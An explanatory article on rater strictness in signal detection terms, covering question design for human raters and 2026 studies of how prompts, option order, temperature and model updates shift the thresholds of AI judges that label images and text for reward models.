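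Choosing each question after seeing the previous answer is more accurate still, because it allows a binary search. For an item at 0.70, the first rater judges whether it is above 0.5 (yes), the second whether it is above 0.75 (no), and the third whether it is above 0.625 (yes). Three answers place the item in one of eight groups instead of four, and k answers raise the accuracy to 1 − 1/2^k. The platform must rank items by the sequence of answers, because a count of yeses distinguishes at most k + 1 groups. Asking in batches keeps much of the benefit, and ten ratings in two batches of five can reach an accuracy of 0.97.

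#### What wording can change

These results assume that the platform can find a question with whatever curve it wants. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that real answers are noisier than sharp thresholds would produce, and that they haven't worked out how quickly this noise shrinks the advantage. They add that splitting a question in two helps however noisy the original is. But the split curves are twice as steep as the original wherever they aren't flat. If the original curve is gradual because raters perceive quality imprecisely, rewording the question can move the threshold but can't sharpen their perception.

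In the signal detection model, asking two questions can then be better or worse than asking one. The table compares 40 raters who all use a threshold of 0 with 40 raters split between thresholds of −1.5 and 1.5. The perceptual noise is 1, and the two pictures to be ranked differ by 0.5. Each entry is the expected difference in the number of yes answers divided by the standard deviation of that difference, so higher is better.

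| Average quality of the two pictures | One question | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 1.28 |
| 2.5 | 0.48 | 1.04 |

Splitting helps when many pictures are far from the original threshold and hurts when most are near it. Online marketplaces show the need for stricter questions. Shan and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which the median seller had 100% positive ratings. An image generator that produces mostly acceptable pictures may also need stricter questions.

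A team can test how strict a question is by asking it about items of known quality. Shan and colleagues describe an experiment by Nikhil Garg and Ramesh Johari that did this with text. Two hundred online workers judged ten short pieces of writing that experts had already rated at five quality levels. Workers were asked whether the writing deserved a certain adjective "or better", with adjectives from "Abysmal" to "Phenomenal". The share of yeses at each level gave the curve for each adjective. The resulting design asked most people about "Fair" when the aim was to rank all the items well, and asked more of them about "Good" when the aim was to separate the best items. None of the adjectives separated the weakest pieces as the experts had.

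Varying the question deliberately avoids the usual harm from varied thresholds, because the team knows which question each rater answered and can assign questions to pictures at random. A reward model trained on the answers should take the question as an input, or at least have a separate threshold for each question. Otherwise, a change in the mix of questions between labelling rounds will look like a change in quality.

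### How far to align raters

Aligning raters makes most sense for rules that the team can settle itself. If some raters fail a picture because of a sixth finger in deep shadow and others pass it, a written rule removes the disagreement without losing anything of value.

When the quality being judged varies by degree, having all raters apply the same threshold loses information about how pictures far above or below it rank against each other. Reference pictures and confidence scales avoid much of this loss because raters report a position on a scale and the team applies the threshold later.

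When thresholds express values, training all raters to apply the majority's standard hides their disagreement. Researchers can undo a statistical correction if they still have the original labels, but they cannot recover a rater's earlier threshold from labels given after training.

Thresholds are therefore worth measuring before changing them. If 20 raters each label the 100 known pictures once before training and once after, the change in c for a single rater has a standard error of about 0.20, so only large shifts will be clear. For the average of all 20, the standard error is about 0.04, which is precise enough to show whether the training made the group stricter, more lenient or merely more alike.

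## Do AI judges have thresholds too?

Many labels now come from AI models instead of people. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), which aims to make image generators follow their prompts more closely, uses a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). The model receives a prompt, a generated picture and a yes/no question about the picture, and its one-word answer becomes the training reward. Two choices make this reward stricter. The instructions reserve "yes" for pictures that "clearly" satisfy the question, and an answer of "irrelevant", used when the question can't be answered from the picture, gets no reward by default.

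If one model labels every picture, no picture gets a stricter rater than any other. But the model still has a threshold, which depends on the prompt and changes when the developer updates the model. Most of the evidence for this comes from models judging text.

### The prompt moves the threshold

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested six open language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, each before and after post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant. The main task was to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German chat message, newspaper passage or textbook summary. Laubrock calculated d′ and c from the probabilities the models gave to the two answers, counting "AI" as the yes answer.

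Swapping the order of the two answer options moved c up or down by 0.78 on average, but d′ by only 0.16. Adding a sentence about the share of AI texts moved c by 0.42 and d′ by 0.13. In an extreme case, one model before post-training called 89% of the chat messages AI-written with one order of the options and none with the other. Laubrock concludes that the threshold is a property of the model and its prompt together.

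A shift of 0.78 is large. A picture judge with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold would approve 50% of a batch in which half the pictures are good. If its threshold became more lenient by 0.78, it would approve 72%.

However, the models were poor at recognising AI texts. Many d′ values were close to zero, and some were negative, meaning that in those cases the models judged human texts to be more AI-like than AI texts. In many conditions they gave nearly every text the same answer. A better judge's threshold might be harder to shift, since the formula for the best threshold divides the effect of prevalence by d′.

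Post-training also changed how the models responded to being told how common AI texts were. When the stated share rose from 20% to 80%, the models before post-training adjusted too little, as people do, shifting their log-odds by 6–51% of the ideal amount. After post-training, five of the six adjusted too much, shifting their log-odds by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount. Telling an AI judge how many bad pictures to expect could therefore make it shift its threshold too far.

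A model can also favour the word "yes" or the first option without favouring a particular verdict. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separated these two tendencies from a preference for one verdict in 1.35 million text-only trials with ten language models. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the wording or position of the answers. Asking each question with the options in both orders and with reversed wording can cancel much of the bias from wording and position, but it does not correct a lenient standard.

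#### Temperature is not a strictness dial

Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested whether the threshold can be adjusted by changing temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks each word. In this preregistered study, three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered 8,000 factual questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Cacioli used the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the evidence that the answer was correct.

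Temperature changed both sensitivity and the threshold. For one model on one set of questions, raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the area under the ROC curve from 0.74 to 0.81 and moved the threshold, c, from −2.85 to −2.07. Sensitivity rose even though the models' accuracy fell, because higher temperatures produced different answers and spread out their probabilities, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate.

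These models were answering questions, not grading answers, so the result doesn't show how much temperature matters for a judge. In the essay-grading study described next, temperature hardly affected strictness. Average scores at temperatures of 0 and 0.7 differed by no more than 9 points out of 1,000 for any of the 11 models tested.

### Twelve graders of the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam from 0 to 1,000. The preregistered audit estimated each judge's severity with a many-facet Rasch model, as researchers do for human examiners. The most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below.

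All 12 models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. A team that chose its judge by correlation could therefore miss a 219-point difference between two models.

Severity also changed in all five model updates or replacements that Sunkavalli examined. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average score for the same essays by 133 points. Agreement with human graders also changed in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's expectation. Grading the same 20 essays with the old and new models would usually reveal four of the five severity shifts, but detecting the smallest, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

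Asking the same model repeatedly made its scores more stable but didn't remove its severity. Averaging the scores of different models doesn't necessarily remove it either. In each of four sets of English essays graded by two trained people, all 11 models tested were stricter than the human average. Averaging the models' scores would still leave them below the human average by about 19% of the scale, whereas the two human graders for each set differed from each other by about 1%.

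Adjusting a model's average score with human-graded essays can correct much of the offset. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the Portuguese essays had passing human scores but were failed by one strict model. Adjusting its average with 100 human-graded essays reduced this share to 10%, but the model then passed another 16% that had failing human scores, so its result still differed from the human one for more than a quarter of the essays. Some of these errors may be the human graders' own, because the scores came from online practice platforms that don't identify their graders.

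Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, also found disagreements that severity doesn't explain. They fitted one Rasch model to 17 AI judges' ratings of news summaries and another to human ratings. The two sets of quality estimates, which account for each rater's severity, correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they compared only the larger AI models with expert human raters. Correcting an AI judge's threshold therefore doesn't ensure that it ranks items as people would.

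### Two copies of the same answer

An AI judge that compares two identical answers should call a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) tests this by showing a judge two copies of the same text and counting how often it prefers one. The test is named after dark current, the faint signal that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

In the main study, two AI judges each compared 102 pairs of identical answers, once under a neutral prompt and once under a strict one. Neither judge ever preferred one copy over the other, though zero out of 102 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 2.9%. When Usami and colleagues later repeated the test with other models, one model preferred a copy twice.

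Blank inputs explain an alarming result from a smaller experiment, in which one model chose one input over the other in 80 of 120 trials. In all 80, both inputs were empty or contained only spaces. The model correctly judged the inputs tied in all 40 trials with real text.

A judge that always answers "tie" would pass this test, so Usami and colleagues also paired each answer with a worse one. The judges missed more real differences with the strict prompt, and their share of correct choices fell from 82% to 59% for one judge and from 87% to 79% for the other. A higher threshold for reporting a difference would produce this drop, but Usami and colleagues caution that the strict prompt might also have made the judges worse at telling answers apart.

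The test can't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient about quality, because even a judge that is far too strict is equally harsh on both copies and still calls a tie.

### Judges that look at pictures

Some studies of vision-language models do separate d′ from c. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether answers to questions about medical images, charts and other pictures were correct. Without explanations, the models accepted 77% of the correct answers and 58% of the wrong ones. These averages imply a d′ of about 0.5 and a c of about −0.5, so the models were weak at telling correct answers from wrong ones and leaned towards accepting.

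Adding a plausible explanation to each answer made the judges even more lenient. On average, c fell by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the kind of explanation, while d′ showed no clear change. The judges accepted more wrong answers but also more correct ones, so overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and reflected little of the effect. Explanations taken from unrelated questions made the judges stricter, raising c by 0.95. A reward pipeline that shows the judge a persuasive description of a picture might therefore get more approvals for the same picture, though Cai and colleagues didn't test how judges rate the quality of generated pictures.

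Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, asked 19 models to sort 198 portraits into real photographs and AI-generated pictures, and compared the results with those of 1,667 adults who had done the same task. With "AI" counted as the "yes" response, the models' criterion c ranged from −1.10 to +1.45, whereas the average for every human age group was near zero. Individual people may still have been biased, because the biases of suspicious and trusting people cancel out in a group average.

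The most sensitive model, Claude Fable 5, had a d′ of 3.41, compared with about 2.4 for young adults. It identified every AI-generated portrait but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as AI. With photographs and AI portraits weighted equally, it scored 89%, about the same as people in their twenties. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, it would score about 96%.

The models saw four labelled portraits before they started. When Kim and colleagues tried six different sets of examples, about a quarter of the answers changed at least once. Some of this was random variation between runs, but for the more stable models, changing the examples had a clearly larger effect than rerunning the same prompt. People's judgments drift with the pictures they have already seen. An AI judge that gets a fresh prompt for each picture can't drift this way, but the examples in its prompt can still change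 its answers.

#### A preference for "same" or "different"

Wu and Latecki (2026), in *Describe, Don't Decide*, asked eight vision-language models 670 questions about whether two things in a picture had the same colour or material. They report accuracy instead of d′ and c, but both can be calculated from the accuracies on same and different pairs if "same" counts as yes. Qwen3.5 judged 97.0% of the different pairs correctly but only 25.6% of the same pairs, which gives a d′ of 1.2 and a c of 1.3, a bias towards answering "different". InternVL3.5 was biased towards "same", with a d′ of 0.8 and a c of −0.3.

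Qwen3.5 had the strongest bias toward answering "different" and also the highest overall accuracy, because three quarters of the pairs were different. The same bias would lower its accuracy much more on a balanced set.

The models' answers also depended on the wording. Asking whether two things were the same and asking whether they were different should get opposite answers, but on average the models gave the same answer to both questions 31% of the time. They did better when they described each object separately and the researchers compared the descriptions, which corrected two thirds of the wrong direct answers. Developers could likewise ask a judge how many fingers each hand has and apply the rule themselves, instead of asking whether the hands look acceptable.

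*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) also calculates d′ and c for models that judge whether two photographs show the same individual animal, because a model that always answers yes would get half of a balanced test right.

#### Judging generated pictures

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for reward modelling. For each of 398 prompts, people checked two pictures, one from an image generator after reinforcement learning and one that a vision-language model had chosen as the best of 16 from the original generator. A second vision-language model and a detector that locates objects and checks their colours then judged the same pictures. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from the published rates.

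| Judge and pictures | Correct pictures passed | Wrong pictures passed | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, best of 16 | 95.0% | 34.7% | 2.0 | −0.6 |
| Vision-language model, reinforcement learning | 95.0% | 18.8% | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Detector, best of 16 | 78.9% | 13.6% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Detector, reinforcement learning | 89.7% | 9.4% | 2.6 | 0.0 |

The vision-language judge was lenient with both sets, but it passed nearly twice as many wrong pictures from the best-of-16 set. This could have happened without a change in its threshold. The model that chose those pictures had already selected ones that looked right to a vision-language model, so the remaining mistakes were hard for a similar judge to spot. In signal detection terms, the wrong pictures showed stronger evidence of being correct, which lowers d′ and also shifts the midpoint from which c is measured.

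As a result, even a fixed judge distorted the comparison between the generators. Reinforcement learning was 5.5 percentage points better according to people, 0.5 points worse according to the vision-language judge, and 10.8 points better according to the detector. Bhatnagar recommends checking the selected pictures by hand, because a judge that is accurate on random pictures may not be accurate on selected ones.

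An AI judge can also be more lenient about some flaws than others. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), a vision-language model's ratings agreed well with people's on whether pictures matched their prompts, but were too lenient on unreadable text and misaligned layouts. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) found that AI judges accepted different shares of artificially altered pictures but ranked the methods used to make them in a consistent order. It advises using the judges' scores only as relative rankings for now.

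### One judge instead of many

Using one AI judge removes the differences between raters that compress a reward model's scores or reverse its rankings, but that judge may be too strict or too lenient. Adding randomly chosen people to a team brings its average threshold closer to the population's, whereas collecting more labels from an AI judge that is stricter than the average person doesn't narrow the gap. Agreement checks wouldn't reveal the error, because a judge that gives the same answers every time agrees perfectly with itself even if its threshold is wrong.

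As with human raters, a constant offset in an AI judge's scores changes which pictures pass a fixed cut-off but not which picture scores best for a given prompt. The offset can also distort a reward model's training data when people label some pictures and an AI judge labels the rest. If people label all the difficult pictures, for example, the reward model may learn the difference between the two standards as a difference in quality.

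Developers can measure the offset by having people label some of the same pictures, as Huang and colleagues did for image edits. The correction stays valid only if developers keep the same model version, prompt, examples and order of options, and repeat the check on pictures the reward model has selected.
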